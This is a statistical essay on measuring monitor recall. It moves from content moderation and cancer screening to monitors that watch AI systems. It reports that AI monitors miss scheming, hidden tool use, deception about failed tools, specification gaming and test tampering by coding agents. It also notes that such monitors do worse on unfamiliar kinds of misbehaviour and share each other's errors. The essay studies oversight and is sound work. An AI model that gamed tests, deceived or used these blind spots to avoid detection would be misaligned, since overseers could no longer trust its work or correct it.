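The estimate stays unbiased even if the second classifier is poor, because its scores only determine which bin an item goes into. Within each bin, people label a random sample of the items. If the classifier is poor, the bins all have similar shares of positives, so binning saves the operator few labels.

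Labeling a larger share of the items whose outcome is less certain reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose the example monitor missed 99 positives, and a second classifier puts 90 of them in a suspicious bin of 9,000 items and the other 9 in a bin of 90,000. With a simple random sample of 3,000 items, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 57. The best split is 1,500 labels for each bin, which cuts the standard error to about 33. A simple random sample would need about 9,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

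In the comment experiment, Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate the filter's omission rate to within a fifth of its value, which puts recall between 29% and 38%. Simple random sampling needed 2,247 labels. They then trained a language model called RoBERTa to score comments and sorted the comments by score into eight equal-sized bins. Annotators labelled 50 comments from each bin as a pilot, and the results determined how many more to draw from each. This method took about 940 labels. Wei and colleagues report savings of up to half, though here the saving was 58%. A much simpler scoring model based on individual words still cut the number to about 1,240.

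The benefit shrinks when positives are rare, because the pilot has to include some positives before it can show which bins need more labels. Larger pilots and fewer bins therefore worked better in the simulations as toxicity became rarer. Simple random sampling also needs many labels when positives are rare, about 96,000 to estimate an omission rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value.

Standard errors also make stratification look safer than it is. In the two-bin example, the 1,500 labels from the larger bin will usually include no positives. By the rule of three, that bin could still contain 180 misses, enough on their own to lower recall to 83%. Extra labels in the suspicious bin can't rule them out. An operator worried about misbehaviour disguised well enough to fool both classifiers therefore needs many labels from the bin that looks cleanest, and loses most of the saving from stratification.

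### Recall of moderation on Reddit

Wei and colleagues also tried the method on December 2022 comments from six Reddit communities. They used 400 labels per community to look for personal attacks among the comments that moderators had left up.

| Community | Personal attacks among visible comments | Share of comments removed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% |
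| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.7% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7.65% | 84% |

These recall figures are upper limits. The text of removed comments wasn't fully available, so the calculation counts every removal as a personal attack. This assumption matters most for r/legaladvice, whose moderators remove many comments for being off topic. If one removal in ten there was for a personal attack, recall was about 36%. Here the omission rate was measured but the precision is unknown, which is the reverse of the usual problem.

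The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives the share of attacks as 1.5%, plus or minus 0.25 points, from 400 labels. Similar relative accuracy would take about 5,000 labels by the paper's own sample-size calculation. A rate of 1.5% in 400 labels is about six attacks, which in a simple random sample would give an interval of roughly 0.6% to 3.2%. Stratification narrows this somewhat, but not by the factor of five that the published interval implies. The finding that recall is low on r/politics holds with wider intervals, but the ranking of communities with similar figures may not.

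The exercise also shows that a regulator has to define both the positives and the population to sample before a recall figure means anything. Positives could be illegal posts or posts that break the platform's own rules. The second group is easier to identify because platforms already have guidelines for it. The sample could come from all visible posts or only from those that users reported. A platform's recall might be high under some of these definitions and low under others.

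### What the EU's reporting templates require

When Wei and colleagues wrote, the draft reporting templates had entries only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final templates, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), have separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which platforms must fill in for each moderation system. Platforms had to collect data using these templates from July 2025, and the European Commission says the first harmonised reports came out in February 2026.

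This is a clear improvement on earlier practice. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* notes that companies rarely included such measures in their transparency reports, although independent experts had urged Facebook in 2019 to publish precision and recall. The templates also list the "miss rate or false negative rate" separately from the "false omission rate", which should discourage platforms from presenting one as the other.

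However, the wording specifies recall "for automatically removed content", and a platform that used only removed content would get 100% because of verification bias. The European Commission requires platforms to describe how they calculated their figures but doesn't prescribe a sampling method or a minimum number of labels. Two platforms could therefore report the same recall based on very different evidence, and readers would have to check their descriptions to find out.

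### Reviewer error

All these calculations treat reviewers' labels as correct. Small labeling errors have little effect when positives are common, but they can badly distort the estimate when positives are rare. Suppose the true omission rate is 0.1%, and reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of clean items as positives. In a sample of 3,000, they will mark about 18 items as positives, and about 15 of those will be mistakes. The table shows the effect on the example monitor, assuming the count of 900 correct flags is still accurate.

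| Reviewers' errors | Items marked positive in 3,000 | Apparent omission rate | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.1% | 90% |
| Mark 0.5% of clean items as positives | 18 | 0.6% | 60% |
| Overlook 30% of positives | 2 | 0.07% | 93% |
| Both | 17 | 0.57% | 61% |

With the same reviewers, a monitor that missed nothing would appear to have a recall of 65%. Reviewing the sample would barely distinguish it from a monitor that missed 99 positives. The reviewers would also almost always mark at least one sampled item as positive, so the rule of three would be of no use.

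An operator who knew the reviewers' false-alarm rate could subtract it, as the Rogan-Gladen formula does. But measuring a rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 items already known to be clean. Even then, the remaining uncertainty in that rate would leave recall anywhere between 86% and 95%, before counting sampling error.

A second review takes much less work. A more careful reviewer can re-examine the 18 items marked positive and reject the 15 mistakes, which adds less than 1% to the number of readings. This works best when the mistakes are slips of attention. If items are ambiguous, two people may make the same mistake, or disagree with no obvious way to settle it. In the Reddit study, two annotators agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.69. These figures suggest that each annotator marked about seven comments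 as attacks and that both marked only about five of the same comments. The 4% disagreement rate is also 40 times an omission rate of 0.1%.

Rechecking the items marked positive can't recover positives that the first reviewer passed as clean. In the example, reviewers who miss 30% of positives leave about one among the nearly 3,000 items they mark clean. A second reviewer who reread 300 of those items would have about a 9% chance of seeing it. If reviewers are known to recognise 70% of positives, the operator can compensate with a larger sample, using about 4,200 apparently clean items instead of 3,000. The operator would need separate evidence for the 70%.

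Reviewers probably overlook a larger share of the positives among unflagged items than among flagged ones, because positives the monitor misses are likely to be harder for people to recognise too. This would make the recall estimate too high. If the two shares were equal, the errors would cancel out. Webber suggests having a more authoritative assessor check a sample of the labels, but adds that this assessor may also make mistakes. If the record that everyone reads doesn't contain the evidence of misbehaviour, more reviewers and larger samples will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

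## Comparing detectors and counting misses that surface later

Sampling unflagged items works when reviewers can label an item by reading it. In medical screening, the label may require a biopsy, and doctors can't perform biopsies on thousands of people who show no sign of disease. They mostly check people who test positive, so, like a monitor's operator, they don't know how many cases they missed. Medical statisticians have tried to estimate that number by giving people a second test or by waiting to see who falls ill later.

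### Verification bias

Verification bias is less extreme when doctors check some of the people who test negative, but it can still be large. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only one in ten of those who test negative, so they find the 80 detected cases and 2 of the 20 missed ones. Recall among the people they checked is 80/82, or 98%, although the test's actual recall is 80%. Precision is 47% both among the people they checked and among all 1,000.

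Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It amounts to r = pq/(pq + e(1 − q)), with the omission rate e estimated from the negatives that doctors checked. In the example, 2 of the 83 checked negatives had the disease, which scales up to 20 of all 830 negatives and gives the correct recall of 80%.

The correction assumes that the checked negatives resemble the unchecked ones. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 hospital patients with chest pain who all had an ultrasound test for coronary disease. Doctors checked the result by angiography, an invasive X-ray of the arteries, in 50 of the 80 patients who tested positive and 28 of the 407 who tested negative. They found the disease in 43 of the 50 and 15 of the 28. Recall is 74% (43/58) before the correction and 24% after it.

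That correction may make recall too low. More than half of the 28 checked negatives had the disease, which suggests that doctors chose to check patients they already suspected had it. If so, the disease was less common among the other 379, and recall was higher than 24%. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, recall could be anywhere from 10% to 83%, even though precision among the checked positives was 86%.

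*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* examines a larger heart-disease data set in which doctors had checked only 97 of 6,745 negatives. It finds the corrections unreliable when the checked group contains few missed cases, and suggests checking a random sample of negatives where that is ethical. When nobody checks any negatives, there is no omission rate to put into the formula.

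### Relative recall

A second detector makes a different measurement possible. Suppose detectors A and B both read the same N items, and reviewers check every item that either one flags. A finds r_A × πN positives and B finds r_B × πN. Dividing the first number by the second gives

r_A / r_B = (positives found by A) / (positives found by B)

The number of positives, πN, cancels, so the operator can calculate the ratio of the two recalls without knowing the base rate. Epidemiologists use this result to compare a new screening test with an old one when they can follow up only the people who test positive on at least one of them. The operator can calculate the ratio of the false-alarm rates in the same way, because the number of negatives also cancels.

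Suppose detector A finds 120 confirmed positives and detector B finds 80, including 60 found by both. A's recall is then 1.5 times B's. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A alone finds 60 positives and B alone finds 20, and if the detectors had equal recall, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 trials.

The ratio is enough to choose between the detectors, but it doesn't determine either one's recall. Recalls of 75% and 50% give the same ratio as recalls of 3% and 2%. The comparison is fair only if reviewers apply the same standard to both sets of flags, preferably without knowing which detector raised them.

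### The union cap

The two detectors together found 120 + 80 − 60 = 140 positives. There are at least that many in total, so A's recall is at most 120/140, or 86%, and B's is at most 80/140, or 57%. These bounds hold regardless of how the detectors work, as long as the reviewers' confirmations are right.

Any source of confirmed positives, including user complaints and audits, can lower the cap in this way, and adding a source can never raise it. If an operator runs five detectors and finds that A caught nearly everything the others caught, the cap on A's recall barely falls. The operator still has no lower limit on A's recall, because all five may have missed the same positives.

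Each positive falls into one of four groups, and the reviews reveal three of them.

| | Found by B | Not found by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 60 | 60 |
| Not found by A | 20 | x |

Li, Chu and Nie state in *A two-stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests* that, without further assumptions, nobody can determine the disease rate among people who test negative twice.

### Capture-recapture

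Ecologists estimate the empty cell by assuming that the two samples are independent. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, they infer that the first catch was a quarter of the population. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) credits this two-sample estimate to Petersen in 1896.

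For the detectors, B's 80 positives serve as the second catch. A found 60 of them, so its estimated recall is 60/80, or 75%. If A's 120 positives are 75% of the total, the total is 160. B found 60 of A's 120, so its estimated recall is 50%. The estimate for x is 20.

Health agencies use the same calculation to estimate what share of cases a reporting system records. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* describes one such use, with a small adjustment to the formula that would change the total here by less than one.

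Independence means that A is as likely to find a positive that B missed as one that B found. In some settings this may be roughly true. *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?* used a capture-recapture model to estimate what share of the interactions between an organism's proteins a laboratory screening method detects. The model's estimate for yeast was 16%, and a comparison with interactions known from the literature gave 15% to 20%. For flies, the model's estimate was 10%, and the comparison gave 6% to 26%. The agreement is encouraging, though both kinds of estimate would be too high if the screens and earlier researchers tended to miss the same interactions.

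### Detectors that find the same cases

The odds ratio between the detectors measures how far they depart from independence. Among the positives B caught, A caught 60 and missed 20, for odds of 3. Among those B missed, A caught 60 and missed x, for odds of 60/x. Dividing 3 by 60/x gives an odds ratio of x/20, so x is 20 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Positives neither found | Total positives | A's recall | B's recall |
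|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 140 | 86% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 150 | 80% | 53% |
| 1 (independence) | 20 | 160 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 40 | 180 | 67% | 44% |
| 10 | 200 | 340 | 35% | 24% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,140 | 11% | 7% |

The three observed counts are the same in every row. Assuming independence, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 146 to 174, well below 340. Collecting more items would narrow the interval but wouldn't make that assumption more credible.

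An odds ratio of 10 can arise simply because some positives are too well disguised for either detector to recognise. Suppose that 160 of the positives are easy and that A and B find them independently, with recalls of 75% and 50%. They would find 60 in common, 60 by A alone and 20 by B alone, and both would miss 20. If there are also 180 positives that neither detector can recognise, the observed counts don't change, but the total is 340 and A's recall is 35%. The capture-recapture estimate is still 160, which is correct for the positives that the detectors are able to find but omits the other 180.

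Less extreme differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If some positives are easier for both detectors, a positive that B found is more likely to be an easy one, so A is more likely to have found it too. This increases the overlap, which lowers the estimated total and makes both recall estimates too high. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. According to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017), researchers often see this kind of dependence in public health and demography, where it makes population estimates too low.

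Dependence can also make two detectors overlap less than independence predicts. For example, two clinics with separate catchment areas share few patients. Two monitors might likewise catch few of the same cases if one reads only an AI system's code and the other reads only its messages. A's recall could then be above 75%, but no higher than the 86% cap.

Two language models are more likely than independent detectors to miss the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often agree on the same wrong answer, especially when they share a developer or base architecture. The correlation is also higher among more accurate models, so an operator who picks the two best monitors may get two that miss the same things. Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily help: *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another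 kind of automated grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that grader's confident errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that estimators that assume independent errors fail when models share errors.

### Replacing the independence assumption

Sun and colleagues recommend using limits on the odds ratio instead of a single value, which turns the estimate into a range. An operator who thinks that A and B tend to find the same cases, but can't say how strongly, can assume an odds ratio of at least 1. A's recall is then at most 75%, below the cap of 86%. A lower limit on recall requires an upper limit on the odds ratio. If the operator can justify a maximum of 10, A's recall is between 35% and 75%.

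The missing odds ratio might be estimated from false alarms. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, show that screening data often contradict independence. They propose estimators that assume two tests are associated in the same way among people with and without the disease. These estimators did better than the older methods in several studies where everyone's disease status was known.

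Suppose monitors A and B process the same 100,000 items and raise 100 false alarms each, with one item flagged by both. The odds ratio among negatives is then about 10. Assuming the same ratio among positives gives a total of about 340 positives and a recall of 35% for A. But a second shared false alarm would lower that recall estimate to about 22%, so the estimate depends heavily on one or two shared false alarms. The two ratios also have no strong reason to match, because shared false alarms come from harmless items that look bad, while shared misses come from bad items that look harmless.

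Adding a third detector lets the operator measure some of the dependence between pairs, but the operator must still make an assumption about the items that all three missed. The usual assumption is that the odds ratio between two detectors is the same for items the third found and items it missed. Sun and colleagues illustrate their notation with a population of 100 in which three samples catch 51 people, leaving 49 unseen. Under the usual assumption, those counts give an estimate of 74 unseen. Only one person appears in all three samples, and a second would have doubled the estimate.

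Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) conclude in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that models can fit the observed counts equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. A good fit is therefore no evidence about the people nobody observed. They argue that researchers who can't justify an assumption from the context should publish no estimate. That seems right for a single recall figure when two monitors are built on similar language models. The operator can still publish the recall ratio and the union cap, which don't depend on the assumption.

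### Interval cancers

Some misses surface later. For example, screening programmes can use cancer registries to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The usual estimate of recall is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total number of screen-detected and interval cancers.

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest recent test of AI in breast screening, used interval cancers as its main outcome. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined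 whether one or two of them read it.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| 95% interval for recall | 76.4% to 84.2% | 68.9% to 78.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which was its aim. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. That range includes 1, so the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The difference in recall was statistically significant.

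The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same number of cancers. The base rate therefore cancels, as it does when two detectors are run on the same items, and the relative recall is about 1.29. However, the ratio of the two published recalls is only 1.09.

The discrepancy comes from the denominators. Adding interval cancers to those found at screening gives about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, its recall was about 62%, not 74%. The missing cancers may have been present in the control group but not yet causing symptoms when follow-up ended. Some might never have caused any, and chance may account for part of the gap. Recall calculated from interval cancers therefore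 has the same weakness as recall calculated from a second detector, because neither counts cases that no one has found.

About 20–25% of interval cancers are clear misses, according to Houssami and Hunter (2017), *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, based on studies in which radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms. If a quarter of the Swedish trial's interval cancers were real misses, recall would be about 94% with AI and 92% without. Re-examination has its own bias, because radiologists who know that a cancer appeared later are more likely to see signs of it.

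### The length of follow-up

A programme that follows women for longer counts more interval cancers and so reports a lower recall. The British screening programme invites women every three years, which makes the effect easy to see. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) covers 7.3 million screenings of women aged 50–64, which found 34,369 invasive cancers. It reports interval cancers by time since screening, and those counts give the following recalls.

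| Length of follow-up | Interval cancers | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4,048 | 89% |
| 2 years | 12,337 | 74% |
| 3 years | 21,281 | 62% |

No length of follow-up gives an exact count of missed cancers, because many have yet to cause symptoms after one year, and by the third year the count includes cancers that began or became visible after the screening. *How does age affect baseline screening mammography performance measures?* calls the usual American cut-off of one year arbitrary. It also reports that fewer than 5% of mammography facilities in the United States can link their results to later diagnoses, which they need to do to count their misses.

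In a bowel-cancer programme in Guangzhou, the follow-up cut-off made an even larger difference. *Current status and challenges of colorectal cancer screening program in Guangzhou, China* reports 915 cancers confirmed by colonoscopy after a positive result and 233 diagnosed within a year of a negative one, which gives a recall of 80%. But by June 2024, registries had recorded 1,826 cancers among people who had tested negative. Of all 3,456 cancers in the screened population by then, 47% were in people who had tested positive.

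Incomplete records also push the recall estimate up. In 1997–98, the British regions reported between 1.6 and 3.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If they had all detected cancers at the national rate, their recall would have ranged from 72% down to 52%. Bennett and colleagues attribute the low rates in some regions partly to poor exchange of data with cancer registries, so the regions with the highest estimated recall may just have recorded fewer of their misses.

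Another method accounts for cancers that screening finds early. Researchers estimate how many cancers would have surfaced in the same people without screening, then count how many surfaced after a negative test. In *Sensitivity of latex agglutination faecal occult blood test in the Florence District*, Castiglione, Visioli and colleagues (2007) applied this method to 27,503 bowel-cancer tests. From local cancer rates, they expected 61 cancers over the two-year follow-up. Sixteen appeared after a negative test, so screening had found the other 45, a recall of 45/61, or 74%.

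The usual calculation gives 80%, because screening found 65 cancers and 65/(65 + 16) is 80%. About 20 of the 65 would not have surfaced within two years. These count as detected cases, but equally slow cancers that the test missed don't count as misses. *Sensitivity and specificity of lung cancer screening using chest low-dose computed tomography* makes the same criticism of the usual method.

The alternative depends on the predicted number of cancers, which may be off if people who attend screening have a different risk from the general population. In Florence, with only 16 interval cancers, the 95% interval ran from 57% to 85%. *Test Sensitivity in the European Prostate Cancer Screening Trial* points out that a randomised trial can supply a better prediction, because its unscreened group shows how many cancers surface without screening.

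The operator of a monitor that blocks what it flags could run a similar trial by switching it off for a random share of traffic, though this would leave that traffic unprotected. If users reported 40 incidents per million sessions without the monitor and 10 with it, the monitor would be stopping 75% of the incidents that users report. If flags are only logged, the operator can skip the trial and check whether the monitor had flagged each reported incident.

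### When the monitor flagged every reported case

Suppose that people report k incidents without having seen the monitor's output, and the logs show that it had flagged all of them. OpenAI has compared its monitoring with employees' reports in this way. If the incidents are a random sample of all positives, the monitor flags each one with probability r, and it flags all k with probability rᵏ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the lowest recall that the result supports with 95% confidence:

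r ≥ 0.05^(1/k)

| Reported cases, all flagged | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

This is the rule of three applied to positives, so the miss rate is below about 3/k. One miss weakens the bound, but if the monitor had flagged 49 of 50 reported cases, its recall would still be at least 91%.

Reported cases are far more informative about recall than sampled unflagged items, because every reported case is a positive and nearly all the sampled items are negatives. Supporting 90% recall takes 29 reported cases, all flagged. With unflagged items, it takes about 3,000, all negative, for the example monitor that flags 1% of items.

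That advantage disappears if the reported cases don't resemble the rest. People report the misbehaviour they notice, which is likely to be the kind that a monitor also catches easily. The monitor that catches 95% of crude misbehaviour but only 20% of careful misbehaviour has a recall of 35% when one case in five is crude. If people report only crude cases, the monitor has a 60% chance of having flagged all of the first ten. If it has, the operator would conclude with 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%.

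The reporters act as a second detector, and here the monitor also found everything they found. The capture-recapture table therefore has a zero in the cell for positives that only the reporters found. The estimated number of positives that both missed is then zero for any finite odds ratio the operator assumes, so the usual correction for dependence doesn't change the estimate.

An operator can limit the claim to the kind of case that people report. If such cases make up a share s of all positives, and the classifier flagged all k reported cases, overall recall is at least s × 0.05^(1/k). With 50 reported cases and s equal to one half, the bound is 47%. But s is another unknown, and the operator can't estimate it from the reports.

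The reports also have to be independent of the monitor and of each other. An employee who looks into an incident because of an alert will always report something that the monitor flagged. Ten complaints about one incident count as one case. If developers adjusted the monitor in response to earlier reports, they can't use those reports to test it. People may also take months to discover an incident, so counts for recent traffic may be incomplete. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, but an AI system's misbehaviour may never be discovered, however long the follow-up, particularly if the system concealed it.

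## Recall measured on labelled and constructed test cases

User reports and random samples can only measure recall on misbehaviour that has already happened in ordinary use. When misbehaviour is rare, developers usually collect or write a test set of examples, run the monitor on them, and report the share that it flags. If the monitor flags 190 of 200 examples, its recall on the test set is 95%. This calculation doesn't need a base rate. As with user reports, every example is a positive, so even a small set can give a useful estimate.

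The measured recall applies only to positives from the same source as the test set. Applying it to deployment assumes that the monitor flags the same fraction of positives there, which can't be verified from the test alone.

### Known positives

Some test positives are real transcripts that people have labelled. Others come from situations that testers set up so that they know the answer in advance. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes several such set-ups for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. In one, a model gets a coding task that is impossible to complete honestly. If its code passes all the tests anyway, it must have tampered with something, and testers know this without having to find the tampering. In another, testers add a hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the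 answers change, the hint was the cause, and the monitor should find signs of its influence.

Labels like these don't depend on human reviewers, who may overlook the same cases as the monitor. But they cover only misbehaviour that a tester thought of. They also become harder to produce as models improve, because a model that rarely cheats produces few positives. For tests like the impossible coding task, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits results based on fewer than three positives. That minimum is low, because even if the monitor flags all three positives, they support a lower bound on recall of only 37%.

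### The mix of test cases

Overall recall is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour. If kind 1 makes up a share w₁ of all positives and the monitor flags a share r₁ of them, and so on, then

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

In deployment, the shares depend on what the AI system does. In a test set, they depend on what its builders put in.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, built 1,505 pairs of responses to the same request, one with misbehaviour and one without. They then tested 22 language models as monitors. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (a correlation of −0.54). The pairs cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

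- safety and permission violations, such as harmful advice or insecure code
- sycophancy and bias, where a misleading cue in the prompt leads the model to abandon a correct answer
- specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how someone will judge its work

The table gives results for four of the monitors when asked for a simple yes or no.

| Monitor | Missed safety violations | Missed sycophancy and bias | Missed specification gaming | False-alarm rate, all kinds |
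|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 29% | 18% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 33% | 10% | 41% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% | 49% | 38% | 39% |

On a test set of only safety violations, DeepSeek-V3 would have a recall of 99% and GPT-4o-mini 51%. On a test set of only sycophancy and bias, GPT-4o-mini would be slightly ahead, at 71% to 67%. The benchmark focuses on cheap models because monitoring requires so much reading. Stronger monitors probably miss less, but their overall recall would still depend on the mix of cases in the test set.

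How testers select cases within each kind can also affect measured recall. Yang and colleagues kept a sycophancy case only if the same model had answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer the cue suggested. They kept a case of specification gaming only if two annotators agreed that the model was gaming the task and not just failing at it. They acknowledge that this puts "verifiability over distributional naturalness". It makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes ambiguous cases, which are probably harder for monitors as well as annotators.

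### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

A test set can't include kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated. Researchers can estimate how well a monitor would catch them by leaving some known kinds out of its training data and then testing it on those. This works poorly for existing commercial monitors, because their developers have already trained them on vast safety datasets and would probably train the next version on any newly published failure.

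Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The training set, part of their benchmark MOOD, has about 85,000 conversations and leaves out seven kinds of failure. They set each threshold so that the model flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They also tried adding two detectors of unusual input. One measures how improbable the text is under a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far a guard model's internal activations are from those that safe conversations produce. The table gives recall for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

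| Test set | Guard model | Guard model with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
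| Average of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues' published averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, are higher because they include the familiar set. A developer who tested the guard model only on familiar cases would report 91% recall. The model's overall recall would be about 85% if a tenth of real positives were unfamiliar, in an even mix of these seven kinds, and 61% if half were.

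These numbers don't measure the recall of a production monitor, whose training data covers many more kinds of failure. But Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data solves the problem, by training guard models on six of the seven kinds and testing them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained a separate model on each of the six and counted the cases that at least one of these models caught. Combining the six kinds in one model helped a lot with hidden tool use and scheming but made little difference to most of the others.

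Yang and colleagues found a similar gap when they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose to 86%. The training and test examples didn't overlap, but they were of the same kind, so keeping the two sets separate did not prevent inflated recall. Both benchmarks take their insecure code from the same earlier research. A monitor trained on that kind of code caught practically all of it, while the guard model trained without any caught none.

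False-alarm rates have the same problem with unfamiliar negatives. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the version with both detectors flagged 97.8%. If 2% of safe traffic looked that unusual, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.9%, rather than the 1% set on familiar conversations. This is easier to fix than low recall because reviewers see false alarms. With only the activation-based detector added, the rate on Swahili was 98.4%, but it fell to 7.6% when that detector's training data included 20 Swahili conversations.

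### OpenAI's tests on real transcripts

Real cases of misbehaviour are less artificial than constructed ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that reads the work of coding agents inside the company and rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. In the later GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI defines severity 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

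| Test cases | Rated severity 3 or above | Rated severity 2 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 21 real transcripts that staff labelled severity 3 | 97.6% | not reported |
| 63 transcripts that staff labelled borderline severity 3 | 69% | 98.2% |
| Severity-3 cases, with their category removed from the monitor's instructions | less than half | 95% |

On two constructed test sets, OAI-repo-sabotage and BashArena, recall was 100.0% and 99.1%.

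The difference between 97.6% and 69% shows how much recall depends on the definition of a positive. If the borderline transcripts count as positives, the pooled recall across all 84 transcripts is 76%. The ratio of clear to borderline cases in real traffic could be quite different from the 21 to 63 here.

Twenty-one transcripts is also a very small sample. OpenAI ran the classifier ten times on each, and 97.6% corresponds to 205 flags in 210 runs. Repeated runs show how consistently the classifier treats the same transcripts, but they don't add new cases. Even if the classifier had flagged all 21 transcripts every time, the bound used earlier for reported cases would put recall at only 0.05^(1/21), or 87%, or higher with 95% confidence. Treating the 210 runs as independent cases would wrongly give a lower bound of 95% from the 205 flags.

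The bound of 87% is also valid only if the transcripts are a random sample of severe cases. OpenAI doesn't explain how staff found them in its description of the test, but it does say that people mainly review transcripts the monitor has rated 3 or 4. If the 21 came from that review queue, the test has verification bias, because it contains only misbehaviour that some version of the monitor had already caught.

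This bias could be large. Suppose the monitor flags half of all severe cases 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, so its recall is 50%. Staff collect the cases it flags and retest it on them. Nearly all of these come from the half it usually flags, so it flags 96% of them in the retest. In general, if the chance r of being flagged varies from case to case, the retest gives the average of r² divided by the average of r, which is never below the true recall. The bias would be smaller if a quite different monitor had found the cases, and it would disappear if staff had found them independently of any monitor.

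The third test in the table checks how well OpenAI's monitor catches new kinds of misbehaviour. The monitor's written instructions describe categories of misbehaviour, including one for anything that fits none of the others. For each labelled example, OpenAI deleted all or nearly all of the description of that example's category and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95% of severity-3 cases a rating of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half a rating of 3. Most of those rated below 3 would have escaped human review, although OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

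This result is more informative about unfamiliar misbehaviour than the 97.6%, but it may still be too favourable. OpenAI already knew about every deleted category, and the language model behind the monitor may recognise such behaviour without a description. If the examples came from earlier flags, they also have the same selection problem as the 21 transcripts.

Developers may have to rely on constructed test cases for the most serious misbehaviour. OpenAI reserves severity 4 for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the monitor has given that rating only by mistake or in synthetic tests. There may have been no real cases, or the monitor may have missed them. Either way, a recall figure for severity 4 depends on how closely the synthetic plans resemble what a misaligned model would do.

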